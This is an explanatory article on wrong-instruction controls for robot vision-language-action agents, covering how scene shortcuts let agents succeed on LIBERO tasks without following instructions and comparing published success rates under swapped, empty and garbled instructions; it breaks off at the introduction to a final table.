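# Wrong-instruction controls in tests of instruction-following agents: setting a floor and reading the margin above it

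## Why task success does not show that an instruction was followed

A wrong-instruction control is a test condition for robots and software agents that act on instructions in ordinary language. The experimenter keeps the scene the same, replaces the correct instruction with a different one, and records what the agent does. If the agent still completes the original task as often as before, its earlier successes did not depend on what the instruction said.

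The control addresses a weakness in how researchers usually grade these agents. They give an instruction, let the agent act, and count how often it achieves the requested result. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) reports that the best robot agents score above 95% on standard benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), but concludes that they largely ignore instructions. An agent can succeed without following the instruction because the scene in front of it often shows which task the tester has in mind. Inferring the task from the scene instead of the instruction is called a scene shortcut.

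### What the agent receives and what it produces

A language-conditioned agent chooses its actions from its observations and a written or spoken instruction. A navigation agent, for example, receives views of a building and a route description, and moves through the building. Most of the recent evidence comes from robot manipulation, where the observations are mainly camera images and the actions are small movements of an arm and its gripper.

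A policy is the trained program that turns observations into actions. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that, at each time step, takes the instruction and the observations so far and outputs a probability distribution over the next action. The instruction stays fixed during the attempt, while the observations change as the robot moves objects.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy of this kind that maps camera images and an instruction to motor actions. It usually builds on a vision-language model, a network already trained on large collections of images and text. In *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the output is a list of seven numbers that drives a simulated Franka Emika Panda, a common research arm. After the arm moves, the cameras supply new images and the model computes a new output.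 π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 are two VLAs that appear often in the literature.

World-action models differ in that they are trained to predict future video as well as actions. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. LingBot-VA learns to forecast video frames and to act within one framework. FastWAM also trains on video, but at test time it skips the explicit forecast and produces actions directly. Jiang and colleagues found the same preference for the familiar object in both model families, although a model trained to foresee the result of its movements might be expected to attend more closely to the result its user wants. The internal difference hardly matters for a wrong-instruction control, because the experimenter needs only to change the input text and watch what the robot does.

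### How a simulator decides success

An episode is one attempt, with a starting state, an instruction, a goal and a step limit. The success rate is the fraction of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal before the limit.

In simulation, a program grades each run. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark that most of this literature uses, gives each task a goal predicate: a function that returns 1 if the state of the simulated world meets the goal and 0 if it does not. A goal consists of one or more simple conditions, such as Open(X), On(A, B) and In(A, B). One example file, for the task "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", contains that sentence on one line and separately lists two conditions, that the top drawer is open and that the bowl is inside it. When both are true, the simulator ends the run and counts a success.

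The success check does not use the instruction. The simulator compares the positions of objects with a list of conditions, and it would return the same 1 if a robot that had never received an instruction met those conditions. This is a sensible way to grade motor skill because it is objective and easy to run, but it does not show why the robot put the bowl in the drawer.

The control is also easy to run because the instruction is separate from the goal conditions. An experimenter can change the instruction and leave the goal conditions alone, and the simulator will count how often the agent completes the old task under the new instruction. To count how often it completes the new task, the experimenter needs a second set of goal conditions.

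### LIBERO's four suites, and RoboTwin 2.0

Liu and colleagues built LIBERO to study lifelong learning, or how a robot that learns tasks one after another carries knowledge from old tasks to new ones. They generated 130 tabletop tasks and supplied 50 human demonstrations of each. They did not design the tasks to test whether robots follow instructions.

Most VLA papers now use 40 of the 130 tasks, in four suites of ten. *DIVA* (2026) describes this selection as the standard protocol. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) describes the structure of all 40, based on the task files. The table follows that description and adds a last column, which counts the tasks that an agent trained on the demonstrations could in principle recognise from the starting scene alone.

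| Suite | Starting scenes | The ten tasks | Recognisable from the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | The same objects in ten arrangements | Put one of two identical bowls on the plate | 10 |
| LIBERO-Object | Ten | Put one particular item in the basket | 10 |
| LIBERO-Goal | One | Ten different goals, among them "turn on the stove" and "put the bowl on the plate" | 0 |
| LIBERO-Long | Nine | Longer tasks, such as "put both moka pots on the stove" | 8 |

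LIBERO-Object is the clearest case of a suite with one task per scene. LIBERO-Long comes close, with a single task in eight of its nine scenes. The ninth, a living-room scene, has two tasks, which differ in the pair of groceries that goes in the basket.

For the purpose of a control, LIBERO-Spatial pairs each starting scene with one task. Trinh and colleagues count it as a single scene, because the objects and the goal never change, and they describe the instruction as selecting which of the two bowls to move. But the arrangement of the objects differs from task to task, and the camera shows the arrangement. An agent that has learned which bowl goes with which arrangement can therefore pick the correct one without the instruction.

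LIBERO-Goal is the exception because it is a multi-goal suite, meaning that it pairs the same starting scene with several different goals. All ten tasks start with the same objects in the same places, every goal is available, and nothing in the image favours one over another. When Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instruction in *When Vision Overrides Language*, some VLAs kept high scores on the other three suites, but all of the VLAs fell to about 10% or less on LIBERO-Goal.

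In the original LIBERO experiments, Liu and colleagues trained the same learner on LIBERO-Long with several encodings of the task sentence, including one that replaced the sentence with a bare label such as "Task 5". They found no statistically significant difference between the versions. This shows that a learner could do just as well in this suite without any description of what to do. It does not show that the learner ignored its text input, since a label also tells tasks apart. Zhao and colleagues note more generally that an obvious target reduces the instruction to a task identifier.

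*RoboTwin 2.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a simulated benchmark of 50 two-armed manipulation tasks, with versions for five types of robot. It varies the clutter, lighting, background, table height and instruction wording, but its designers deliberately leave out distracting objects that resemble the ones the task needs.

### Two agents with the same score

A hypothetical test takes place in a kitchen with a bowl, a plate, a stove and a cabinet. Its only instruction is "put the bowl on the plate", and two agents each attempt it 100 times.

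The first agent uses the sentence to work out which object to move and where to put it. The second ignores the sentence and, whenever the cameras show this kitchen, picks up the bowl and sets it on the plate. The two grip equally well, and each drops the bowl in five episodes and scores 95%.

More testing with the same request will not distinguish the two agents. Ten thousand more episodes would only measure the 95% success rate more precisely, and different lighting or a cluttered table would test how well each agent recognises a bowl. Rewording the request as "set the bowl down on the plate" would not help either, and might mislead. The second agent ignores the request, so rewording does not affect it, while the first might occasionally stumble over an unfamiliar verb. A tester who took stable scores under rewording as a sign of understanding would then prefer the wrong agent.

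Now the tester leaves the kitchen as it is and says "put the bowl on the stove". The first agent carries the bowl to the stove, and the second carries it to the plate, as before. A single episode is normally enough to tell them apart, since the first agent has no reason to put the bowl on the plate. But if the bowl falls early, the episode gives little evidence of where the agent was taking it. Real agents seldom follow every instruction or ignore every one. If an agent follows only some instructions, or follows them only part of the time, the tester needs rates over many episodes.

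Existing benchmarks contain many situations like the test kitchen. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the RoboTwin block-handling tasks on which they based the scenes in *MANIPSCOPE*, a benchmark built on RoboTwin 2.0. Each task has one fixed goal, and its instructions all paraphrase that goal, so the wording never has to distinguish one object from another.

### The control and its vocabulary

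The wrong-instruction control measures how many episodes succeed without the correct instruction, just as the placebo group in a drug trial measures how many patients recover without the drug.

The replacement text can be a swapped instruction or an unreadable one. A swapped instruction names another task that the agent could do in the same scene, such as "put the bowl on the stove" in the example, so the tester can check whether the agent does that task. An unreadable instruction, which may be an empty string, gibberish or an unrelated sentence, names no task. No action is correct in that case, so the tester learns what the agent does when it hasn't been asked to do anything.

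An agent often carries out the same task in a scene whatever it is told. This is its default task. For the second agent, it is putting the bowl on the plate. In trained VLAs, the default tends to be the task that the demonstrations showed in that scene. Fang and colleagues plotted where π0.5 closed its gripper over 50 attempts. Even with no instruction, the grasps clustered mainly around the object from the training task.

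An instruction-blind agent is one whose behaviour does not depend on the instruction. The second agent is an imaginary example. Even if nobody builds such an agent, it is useful because it gives a score to compare against. This score, the blind floor, is the success rate that an instruction-blind agent with the same motor skill as the agent being tested would reach on the suite. In the test kitchen, the blind floor is 95%. It is much lower on a multi-goal suite, since one fixed behaviour cannot satisfy several different requests. Hou and Zhao put the maximum success rate for an agent that ignores language at one in ten when ten tasks share a scene.

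The swap floor is the rate at which the tested agent completes a task while instructed to do a different one. In the kitchen, the tester says "stove" and counts how often the bowl ends up on the plate. The swap floor is about zero for the first agent and 95% for the second.

The margin is the success rate under the correct instruction minus a stated floor, in percentage points. Against the swap floor, the first agent has a margin of about 95 points and the second has none. Both have a margin of zero against the blind floor, even though the first follows every instruction it receives, because the kitchen test had only one task and an agent with the same grip but no access to the words would score as high as either of them. A zero margin over the blind floor can therefore come from a fault in the test rather than in the agent, and a reader who sees a margin without its floor cannot tell whether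 the test or the agent is at fault.

Competence is the probability that an agent completes a task once it has attempted it. Both kitchen agents have a competence of 95%. Measuring competence separately distinguishes failing at a task from attempting the wrong one. An agent that always attempted the right task but dropped the bowl half the time would score 50% on task success, and so would an agent that never dropped anything but attempted the wrong task half the time. Zhao and colleagues separate these cases by scoring stages of the episode. They count reaching for the wrong object as a failure to connect the words with the scene, and reaching the right object but failing to lift it as a failure of control.

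Competence can also differ between tasks. If an agent fails to put the bowl on the stove, the stove may be out of its reach, or the simulator's conditions for that goal may contain a mistake. To show that the requests can be met, the tester can run a positive control, a system known to follow instructions, on the same episodes. Li and colleagues used an agent built on the language model GPT-6, with tools for operating the robot. Hou and Zhao instead verified in the simulator that the robot could grasp each newly named object and reach each new destination, and that the simulator could detect success.

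## How a scene gives away the task

An agent can learn to ignore its instructions through ordinary training on ordinary data, even if its program has no defect. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to how people collect robot demonstrations. An operator sets up a scene and performs one task in it many times, then sets up another scene for another task. In the recordings, a cabinet almost always appears with "open the cabinet", and a bottle with "pick up the bottle", so someone who saw only the images could guess nearly every instruction.

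The agent then learns by imitation. At each training step, the network receives an image and an instruction from a demonstration and predicts the operator's next movement. The training program then adjusts the network to reduce the prediction error. If the cabinet appears only with "open the cabinet", the network can learn to reach for the handle whenever it sees the cabinet. Using the instruction as well would not reduce the error any further, so training does not favor it.

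### How much an instruction can add

Lian and colleagues express this with Bayes' rule, which splits the policy into a part that depends only on the scene and a part that depends on the instruction:

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(ℓ | a, v) × p(a | v) / p(ℓ | v)

Here v is what the cameras show, ℓ is the instruction and a is an action. The left-hand side is the policy, the probability of each action given the scene and the instruction. On the right, p(a | v) is the vision-only prior, which is how often the demonstrations contain that action in that scene, whatever the instruction. The term p(ℓ | v) is the probability of the instruction given the scene alone, and p(ℓ | a, v) is its probability given both the scene and the action. The instruction therefore affects the policy only through the ratio of p(ℓ | a, v) to p(ℓ | v).

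In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one scene. Suppose that all ten have equally many demonstrations and that only "turn on the stove" involves reaching for the stove's knob. If we consider only which way the arm reaches, the vision-only prior for the knob is 0.1, because one demonstration in ten goes that way. The probability that the instruction is "turn on the stove" is 0.1 given the scene alone, p(ℓ | v), and 1 given that the arm also reaches for the knob, p(ℓ | a, v). Under that instruction, the agent should therefore reach for the knob with probability 1 × 0.1 / 0.1 = 1. For "put the bowl on the plate", p(ℓ | a, v) is 0, so the agent should never reach for the knob. In a scene with only one task, p(ℓ | v) and p(ℓ | a, v) are both 1, so they cancel and leave the vision-only prior. An agent could learn this policy perfectly while ignoring the instruction.

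The same point can be put as a limit on information:

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The entropy H(ℓ | v) measures, in bits, how uncertain the instruction remains after one sees the scene. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(ℓ | a, v) is the uncertainty that remains after one sees the action too. The difference, I(ℓ; a | v), is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the instruction reveals about the action beyond what the scene reveals. H(ℓ | a, v) cannot be negative, so the difference cannot exceed H(ℓ | v).

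For a single scene, the entropy is the sum of −p × log₂ p over the possible instructions, and it limits how much information the instruction can add. With one task, p is 1 and the entropy is 0 bits, so the instruction can add nothing. With ten equally likely tasks, each p is 0.1 and the entropy is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Real collections can fall between these cases. If one task makes up 91% of the demonstrations in a scene and nine others make up 1% each, the limit is only about 0.7 bits, even though all ten tasks are possible.

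The instruction can provide at most 3.3 bits, and it does so only if the action identifies the task completely. "Put the bowl on the plate" and "put the bowl on the stove" both begin with grasping the bowl, so the action at that stage does not distinguish them. The limit also falls during an episode, because an image of the gripper holding the bowl already makes "turn on the stove" unlikely.

Varied wording can make the entropy misleading. If ten paraphrases of a single task are equally common, H(ℓ | v) is again 3.3 bits, but the operator moves the same way after each one, so the mutual information is zero. Li and colleagues found this in RoboTwin's block-handling tasks. The relevant uncertainty for instruction following is about which task the user wants, and more paraphrases do not increase it.

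Lian and colleagues conclude that when H(ℓ | v) is close to zero, imitation cannot teach a network to depend on the instruction beyond what the scene already provides. They call this information collapse. The bound is correct, but it describes the demonstrations, and a network trained on them may still respond to the instruction. Training scores the network only on scenes paired with their own instructions, so the error doesn't reflect what the network would do if it saw the cabinet and received "pick up the bottle". Two networks could fit the demonstrations equally well and differ only when the instruction is wrong, like the two agents in the test kitchen. The bound shows that ignoring the instruction doesn't increase the training error, but experiments are needed to determine whether agents do ignore it.

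### Setting the instruction against the scene

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, ran such experiments using cue conflict, a method from the study of human perception. A person receives two conflicting cues to the same quantity, and their answer shows how much weight they gave each one. The human brain tends to weight conflicting sensory cues by their reliability. Xie and Alanwar wanted to know whether artificial networks do the same or drop a cue that was redundant in training.

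In Xie and Alanwar's robot experiments, the two cues were the scene and the instruction. They ran their main agent, OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model with seven billion parameters, for 21,350 episodes in LIBERO, and then ran π0.5 for another 5,400. They started each conflict episode from the initial state of one task and gave the agent the instruction for another task that was possible in the same scene. The swap follows an earlier benchmark, LIBERO-CF. Xie and Alanwar added a comparison between suites and gradually degraded the text in six levels: the original sentence, a paraphrase, the sentence with 30% of its words deleted, its content words only, random letters, and an empty string.

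At each step, the program checked the goal conditions of every task in the suite. When the agent met the conditions for any task, the program ended the episode and recorded that task as completed. If the agent failed to follow the instruction, the program could therefore record either the scene's own task or no task.

The suites differ in how many swaps they allow. In LIBERO-Goal, each of the ten tasks can take the instructions of the other nine, which gave 450 conflict episodes at each level of text with five starting states. Each LIBERO-Object scene allowed five swaps. LIBERO-Spatial allowed none because its ten tasks share one goal, so the agent received only the matching instruction in its six forms.

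OpenVLA-OFT behaved in opposite ways in the first two suites. In LIBERO-Goal, it completed the instructed task in 97% of swapped episodes with either the original sentence or a paraphrase. The rate fell to 74% with content words only and to 67% with words deleted at random. In LIBERO-Object, it completed the instructed task in 0 to 1% of swapped episodes and the scene's own task in 97 to 100%, even when the instruction was intact and named another visible object.

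When random letters or an empty string replaced the instruction, the agent in LIBERO-Goal still completed the assigned task in 10 to 13% of episodes. Without readable text, it carried out a single default task, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on the stove. The simulator recorded a success whenever that happened to be the assigned task, even though the agent wasn't following an instruction. Any one default task is the assigned task in nine of the 90 combinations of starting task and swapped instruction, so coincidence alone would give a success rate of 10%, close to the observed rate.

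OpenVLA-OFT has separately trained weights for each suite, which could have caused the contrast. Xie and Alanwar therefore repeated the test with one agent trained on all four suites. It completed 98% of swapped instructions in LIBERO-Goal and 0% in LIBERO-Object. Because the same agent followed instructions in one kind of scene and ignored them in another, no single verdict on its instruction following would have been correct for both.

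π0.5 matched OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO-Goal, where it completed 97% of swapped instructions and also fell back on one default task when the text was unreadable. In LIBERO-Object it did something different. It completed the instructed task in 28% of swapped episodes, the scene's own task in 30%, and neither in 42%, and the split was similar for every scene. The instruction evidently still affected what it did. It did not affect it enough to make the agent reliable, and Xie and Alanwar interpret the 42% as the price of keeping a redundant cue at a weight that fails when the cues conflict. Their records cannot show what went wrong in those episodes, because the simulator registered only completed tasks. An agent that hesitated between two objects would have counted the same as one that picked the requested object and dropped it.

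Models do not always favor visual cues over language. In a separate experiment, Xie and Alanwar asked six vision-language models to locate a marker on a ruled line, using an image of the line and a sentence that gave an interval for the marker's position. Between 39 and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated interval. The models often relied on the text when they should have combined it with the image, so a general weakness in processing text does not explain why robot agents neglect their instructions.

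### A tag that the agent never learned

The comparison between suites is only a correlation, because LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-Object differ in their objects and tasks as well as in how much the instruction adds. To test the cause directly, Xie and Alanwar made LIBERO-Goal's instructions redundant by painting a small coloured square in the corner of the main camera image in every training frame. Each of the ten tasks had its own colour, so H(ℓ | v), the uncertainty about the instruction given the image, fell from about 3.3 bits to zero. They trained one agent with the squares and a control agent without them, both from the base OpenVLA model and the same 428 demonstrations.

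The tagged agent did not ignore instructions as the LIBERO-Object agent did, so redundancy alone does not seem to cause the problem. When the tag named one task and the instruction another, the tagged agent completed the instructed task in 92% of episodes, against 93% for the control agent. The tag also did not help when the instruction was unreadable. The tagged agent then completed the task that the colour indicated in 7 to 8% of episodes, and the control agent, which had no tag, completed the corresponding task in 3 to 6%. Removing the tag at test time, or changing it to match the swapped instruction, changed no result by more than five percentage points.

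In the tagged data, the instruction added 0 bits once the agent had seen the image, yet the agent still followed the instruction. The tag likewise adds 0 bits once the agent has the instruction. Because both cues have the same informational value, a purely informational explanation cannot predict which one the agent will use.

Xie and Alanwar attribute the result to what the base model had learned before this training began. It could already use instructions, and that ability was enough to fit the demonstrations. Little error remained for the tag to reduce, so the network never learned what the colours meant. In LIBERO-Object, the arrangement of objects played the same role, because the vision part of the network already represented it. They compare this with the Stroop effect, in which a fluent reader is slower to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green, because reading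 is so well practised. A child who cannot yet read is unaffected.

The head start is a plausible explanation, but the experiment does not establish it. Xie and Alanwar trained only one agent with the tag, for 15,005 steps, using a method that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The square was 32 pixels wide in a 256-pixel image, and random cropping during training sometimes trimmed it. They did not train an agent with the tag and no instruction, which would have shown whether this network could learn to use the colours at all. The agent may therefore have relied on the instruction rather than the tag because the instruction had a head start, or because the tag was hard to learn.

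Zero entropy does not guarantee that an agent will ignore its instructions. In LIBERO-Object, the instruction added nothing for either agent, yet OpenVLA-OFT ignored it and π0.5 did not. When a scene supports only one task, an agent can do without the instruction, but whether it does depends on what it had learned before and how it was trained. The bound is more useful when a scene supports several tasks. If a scene supports ten tasks and an agent reliably completes whichever one the user names, it must be getting the choice from the instruction.

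### Five agents with an empty instruction

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, a study of the internal workings of five VLAs, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) replaced the instruction with an empty string and counted how often each agent still completed the scene's task. The table shows their results beside those of Xie and Alanwar, whose ranges cover both random letters and an empty string. A dash means there is no result for that combination.

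| Agent | Study | Goal (%) | Spatial (%) | Object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Xie and Alanwar | 10–13 | 61–64 | 97–100 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Grant and colleagues | 12 | 58 | 96 |
| π0.5 | Xie and Alanwar | 7–12 | 76–79 | 62–72 |
| π0.5 | Grant and colleagues | 6 | 55 | 32 |
| X-VLA | Grant and colleagues | 10 | 48 | 60 |
| GR00T N1.5 | Grant and colleagues | 0 | – | 70 |
| SmolVLA | Grant and colleagues | – | – | 0 |

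In both studies, every agent with results in both suites did far better without an instruction in LIBERO-Object than in LIBERO-Goal. The two studies report nearly the same figures for OpenVLA-OFT. Grant and colleagues also tested two of the agents with the wrong object name in the instruction. GR00T N1.5 still completed the original task in 50% of LIBERO-Object episodes and in none of the LIBERO-Goal episodes. X-VLA completed it in 60 to 90% of LIBERO-Object episodes and 4 to 10% of LIBERO-Goal episodes.

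The studies agree much less on the size of the effect. For π0.5 in LIBERO-Object, Grant and colleagues report about half the success rate that Xie and Alanwar found. One known difference is that Grant and colleagues started all 50 episodes of each task from a single fixed layout, while Xie and Alanwar used five layouts. Neither study tested whether this explains the gap. A measure of how much an agent depends on its instructions may therefore not hold in another test of the same model.

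SmolVLA is the clearest exception to the idea that agents ignore an instruction whenever the scene makes it redundant. In LIBERO-Object, it succeeded in 89% of episodes with the correct instruction and in none of 500 with an empty one, although the layout identified every task. A version of SmolVLA trained on another benchmark, MetaWorld, succeeded in 82% of the easy tasks without an instruction and 85% with one. The failure in LIBERO-Object does not show that SmolVLA understood its instructions there, because an empty string never occurred in training and the agent may just need some familiar text to move properly.

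Grant and colleagues also asked whether the instruction is missing from the network or present but unused. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take the network's internal activity as input, to identify which kind of prompt the agent had received. The probes were right more than 99% of the time, even for agents whose behaviour hardly changed with the prompt. So information about the text reaches the late layers. But this is an easy test, because a classifier can tell an empty string from a sentence without any information about what the sentence means.

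A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers gave π0.5 a string of filler words in LIBERO-Goal, and it completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 episodes. When they replaced the activity at those words' positions with activity recorded under the true instruction, it succeeded in 137 of 150, almost as often as with the instruction itself. Activity copied from another task's instruction had no such effect. This part of the network therefore determines which task π0.5 carries out in a scene with several goals. Similar edits worked in three of the four other VLAs, but not in OpenVLA-OFT.

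Grant and colleagues found that changing the object's name made no statistically significant difference to where π0.5 finished its movement. They infer that the agent needs an object name to begin but does not use it to decide where to go. Their own tests in LIBERO-Goal make that inference hard to accept. When they gave π0.5 the instruction for a different task, its success at the original task fell from 91.5% to zero. The 97% that Xie and Alanwar measured in the same suite is also hard to explain unless the words help to direct the arm. Changing one noun can produce a request that the agent never saw in training, so changing a noun and swapping the whole instruction may test different things.

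### Whether ignoring a redundant instruction is a fault

The bound suggests a defence of ignoring instructions, which Lian and colleagues call a pathology. If the scene always determines the task, an agent that ignores the instruction makes no additional errors on its training data and has one less input that can go wrong. In LIBERO-Object, unreadable instructions hardly affected OpenVLA-OFT, while π0.5, which still partly depended on the instruction, failed in about a third of episodes. For a machine that does one job at one workstation, OpenVLA-OFT is the better choice because it would keep working after a typing mistake or a speech recognition failure.

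The defence fails when a user reasonably asks for another object on the table, because OpenVLA-OFT will still put the usual object in the basket almost every time. If an agent always succeeds at the usual task and never does anything else, its success rate is 80% when a fifth of its users want a different object and 50% when half of them do. These errors can be hard to notice because the robot smoothly completes a sensible task, and an onlooker who had not heard the request would count it as a success.

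The 0 to 1% success rate on swapped requests may not be a fair measure of instruction following. Each arrangement in the LIBERO-Object demonstrations has one target, so the agent never practised picking up the other objects from those positions and may have lacked the skill to fetch them. But lack of skill does not explain why OpenVLA-OFT completed the demonstrated task instead in at least 97% of episodes, since an agent that tried to follow the request without the skill would fumble or fail.

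The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the agent, in use, will face only the requests it was trained on. Both sides can accept the same measurements and still differ on this. For a robot sold on its ability to take instructions, that assumption is hard to defend, since people have most reason to speak to a robot when the scene doesn't already make clear what they want.

To keep the scene from giving away the task, Lian and colleagues recommend collecting demonstrations in ambiguous scenes, where only the instruction identifies the task. Because recording new data is expensive, they also propose a change to training that rewards the difference between the agent's policy and its vision-only prior. This raised average success on four simulated tasks from 55.2% to 66.5%, but the gain could come from better motor control as well as from closer attention to the instruction. Their test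 with real vegetables is more relevant, because the demonstrations for all four vegetables came from the same scene. In that test, success rose from 71 to 97 of 120 attempts. Xie and Alanwar likewise recommend training data in which the scene and the instruction each carry information that the other lacks. Their tag experiment also shows that a cue can identify the task in every frame and still have no effect on what the agent learns, so changing the data may not change the agent's habits.

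## Which wrong instruction to use

The wrong instruction can be anything from an empty string to a request for another object on the table, and the choice can reverse the result. In LIBERO-Object, π0.5 still completes almost every task when random nouns replace the object names, but it fails about a third of them when a random sentence replaces the whole instruction. In both cases, the instruction no longer asks for the task that the simulator checks.

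The table shows eight substitutes for "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". Besides the ketchup and the basket, the LIBERO-Object scene for this task contains barbecue sauce, salad dressing, alphabet soup, cream cheese and milk.

| Substitute | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Empty string | No text | Wait |
| Gibberish | "fdsgfdsgsd" | Wait, or ask the user to repeat |
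| Generic command | "do something" | Ask, or do any harmless task |
| Unrelated sentence | "The rusty lamp is resting next to the whale" | Wait |
| Random noun | "pick up the umbrella and place it in the volcano" | Report that there is no umbrella |
| Absent object | "pick up the orange juice and place it in the basket" | Report that there is none, or suggest another object |
| Contradictory request | "pick up the ketchup without touching it" | Point out the contradiction |
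| Another valid task | "pick up the milk and place it in the basket" | Put the milk in the basket |

Only the last substitute gives the agent a specific task that it can carry out and the tester can check. With most of the others, the agent should hold still or ask, and a VLA that outputs only motor commands cannot ask. The tester can still count how often the ketchup ends up in the basket, but needs to decide beforehand what a high or low count means.

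### Changes an agent should survive and changes it should not

Researchers found the same problem earlier in text models. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (2022), Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 prompts for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some prompts described the task well, some were irrelevant and some were misleading. The models learned about as fast with many of the irrelevant and misleading prompts as with the good ones. When the models also saw labelled examples, they could learn the task from those and ignore the prompt, much as a robot agent can work out its task from the scene.

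Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) sorted changes to a robot arm's instructions into two classes in *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation Tasks*. An agent should still succeed after a plausible change, such as a paraphrase, but its success should fall to near chance after an unrealistic one, such as nonsense or a missing instruction. They tested four network designs on VIMA-Bench, a simulated tabletop benchmark whose instructions mix words with pictures of the objects.

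Nonsense instructions lowered the success rate, but not to chance. One agent design completed 82.7% of the easiest tasks with the correct instruction, 56.7% when random words replaced the text and 50.8% when random characters did. The nonsense instructions kept the pictures of the objects, so the agent still had part of the request. But it also completed 52.4% when the researchers masked the whole instruction, pictures included, and only 36.3% when they masked the words alone. Removing more information raised the score by 16 points. Every training instruction began with words, and Parekh and colleagues suspect that the agents struggled with instructions that did not.

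The time limit also changed the result. VIMA-Bench lets an agent try again after a mistake, so an agent with no instruction can try different actions until one succeeds. Without an instruction, a second design completed 30.9% of the easiest tasks when Parekh and colleagues allowed mistakes and 7.0% when they did not. With the correct instruction and no mistakes allowed, it completed 72.2%. A tester who gives the agent time for several attempts may therefore conclude that the scene revealed the task when the agent actually succeeded by trial and error.

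In a later paper, *LIBERO-PRO*, which extends LIBERO with altered objects, positions, instructions and surroundings, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) criticise agents both for carrying on when the instruction is gibberish and for failing when it is paraphrased. These criticisms are consistent because an agent should stop when a change makes the instruction unrealistic, as gibberish does, but not when the change is a plausible one such as a paraphrase.

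Experiments since 2024 have exposed two gaps in the scheme. It does not cover valid requests for a different task, where the agent should neither continue the original task nor simply fail. It also treats a lower success rate under nonsense instructions as the desired result, although an agent can fail under nonsense for reasons unrelated to understanding its instructions.

### Text that names no task

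A high score on the original task under an empty string or gibberish is easy to interpret. The agent had no usable request, so it chose its actions from the scene or from habit. Zhou and colleagues replaced the LIBERO-Object instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx", and the robot followed nearly the same path to the salad dressing. They report trajectories but no success rates for this test, so the result shows that an agent can behave this way but not how often it does.

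*Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites similar findings from *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that varies LIBERO's language, camera views, lighting and layouts. Models tested on it often ignored the instruction entirely and did what the scene made most likely.

A low score is much harder to interpret. The agent may have depended on the instruction to choose its task. It may have waited because it had not been asked to do anything, which is the right response. Or the text may have been so unlike anything in training that the agent moved badly, even though it could still identify the task from the scene.

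The experiments of Zhan and colleagues help to separate these explanations. They gave π0.5 an empty string and the generic command "do something", and then repeated the test with a modified version of the agent. The modification, which they call residual affordance steering, strengthens the influence of the instruction by computing each action twice:

s̃(a) = s(a | o, ∅) + γ × [s(a | o, ℓ) − s(a | o, ∅)]

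Here s is the network's score for an action a, o is what the robot observes, ℓ is the instruction and ∅ is an empty instruction. The bracket is the difference the instruction makes, and γ, which is greater than 1, enlarges it. The table gives success rates on the original task, in percent.

| Suite | π0.5, correct instruction | π0.5, empty | π0.5, "do something" | Modified, empty | Modified, "do something" |
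|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 95.4 | 65.0 | 47.8 | 87.0 | 86.6 |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.4 | 51.8 | 56.2 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.2 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 9.2 |
| LIBERO-Long | 89.6 | 72.0 | 72.8 | 84.8 | 81.4 |

In LIBERO-Object, the modified agent completed 99.4% of the tasks with no instruction, so the scene contained everything it needed. The unmodified π0.5 lost almost half of its successes on the same tasks without the instruction, but that drop does not show that it had relied on the instruction in about half of its episodes.

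The steering cannot have produced this gain, because when the tester's instruction is empty, ℓ equals ∅, the bracket is zero, and γ has no effect. Averaged over the four suites, success with an empty instruction was indeed similar at a γ of 1.05 (70.0%) and a γ of 3 (68.8%), against 50.1% for the unmodified agent. The gain must therefore come from how the modified agent was trained. Its training probably included empty instructions, since the method needs a sensible prediction for that case. If so, the unmodified agent failed largely because an empty string was unfamiliar.

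The LIBERO-Goal results support this reading. Ten tasks are possible in its scene, so training with empty strings could not teach an agent which one the tester wants. The modified agent stayed at about 10% there.

Zhan and colleagues count success under an empty instruction as robustness and include it in the average they use to compare agents. In a wrong-instruction control, the same success is evidence against instruction-following, because an agent that fetches the salad dressing when nobody has asked for it is acting on the scene alone. They also list as a limitation that their agent may hesitate or do nothing after a vague command such as "do something", but in their LIBERO-Object results, success after that command rose from 56.2% to 99.2%.

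Another weakness of the generic command "do something" is that any action satisfies it, so an agent that understood it perfectly could still put the salad dressing in the basket. A high score with this command is therefore weaker evidence of a scene shortcut than the same score with an empty string. A low score is no easier to interpret than one with an empty string, since the phrase may be just as unfamiliar to the agent.

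Some corrupted instructions remain readable. Zhan and colleagues' "random" condition shuffles the words of the correct instruction, and π0.5 still completed 94.8% of LIBERO-Goal. The shuffled words still name the objects, so this score doesn't show that the model ignores language. Masking words at random has the same drawback. When each word had an 80% chance of being masked, π0.5 completed 24.6% of LIBERO-Goal, more than twice its score with an empty string, presumably because the surviving words sometimes identified the task.

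### A random noun and a random sentence

Jiang and colleagues tested four agents with two further substitutes. They either replaced the object names in the correct instruction with random nouns or replaced the whole instruction with a sentence of random words. They kept the scene unchanged and scored every episode on the original task. Each cell gives the success rates in percent with the correct instruction, random nouns and a random sentence.

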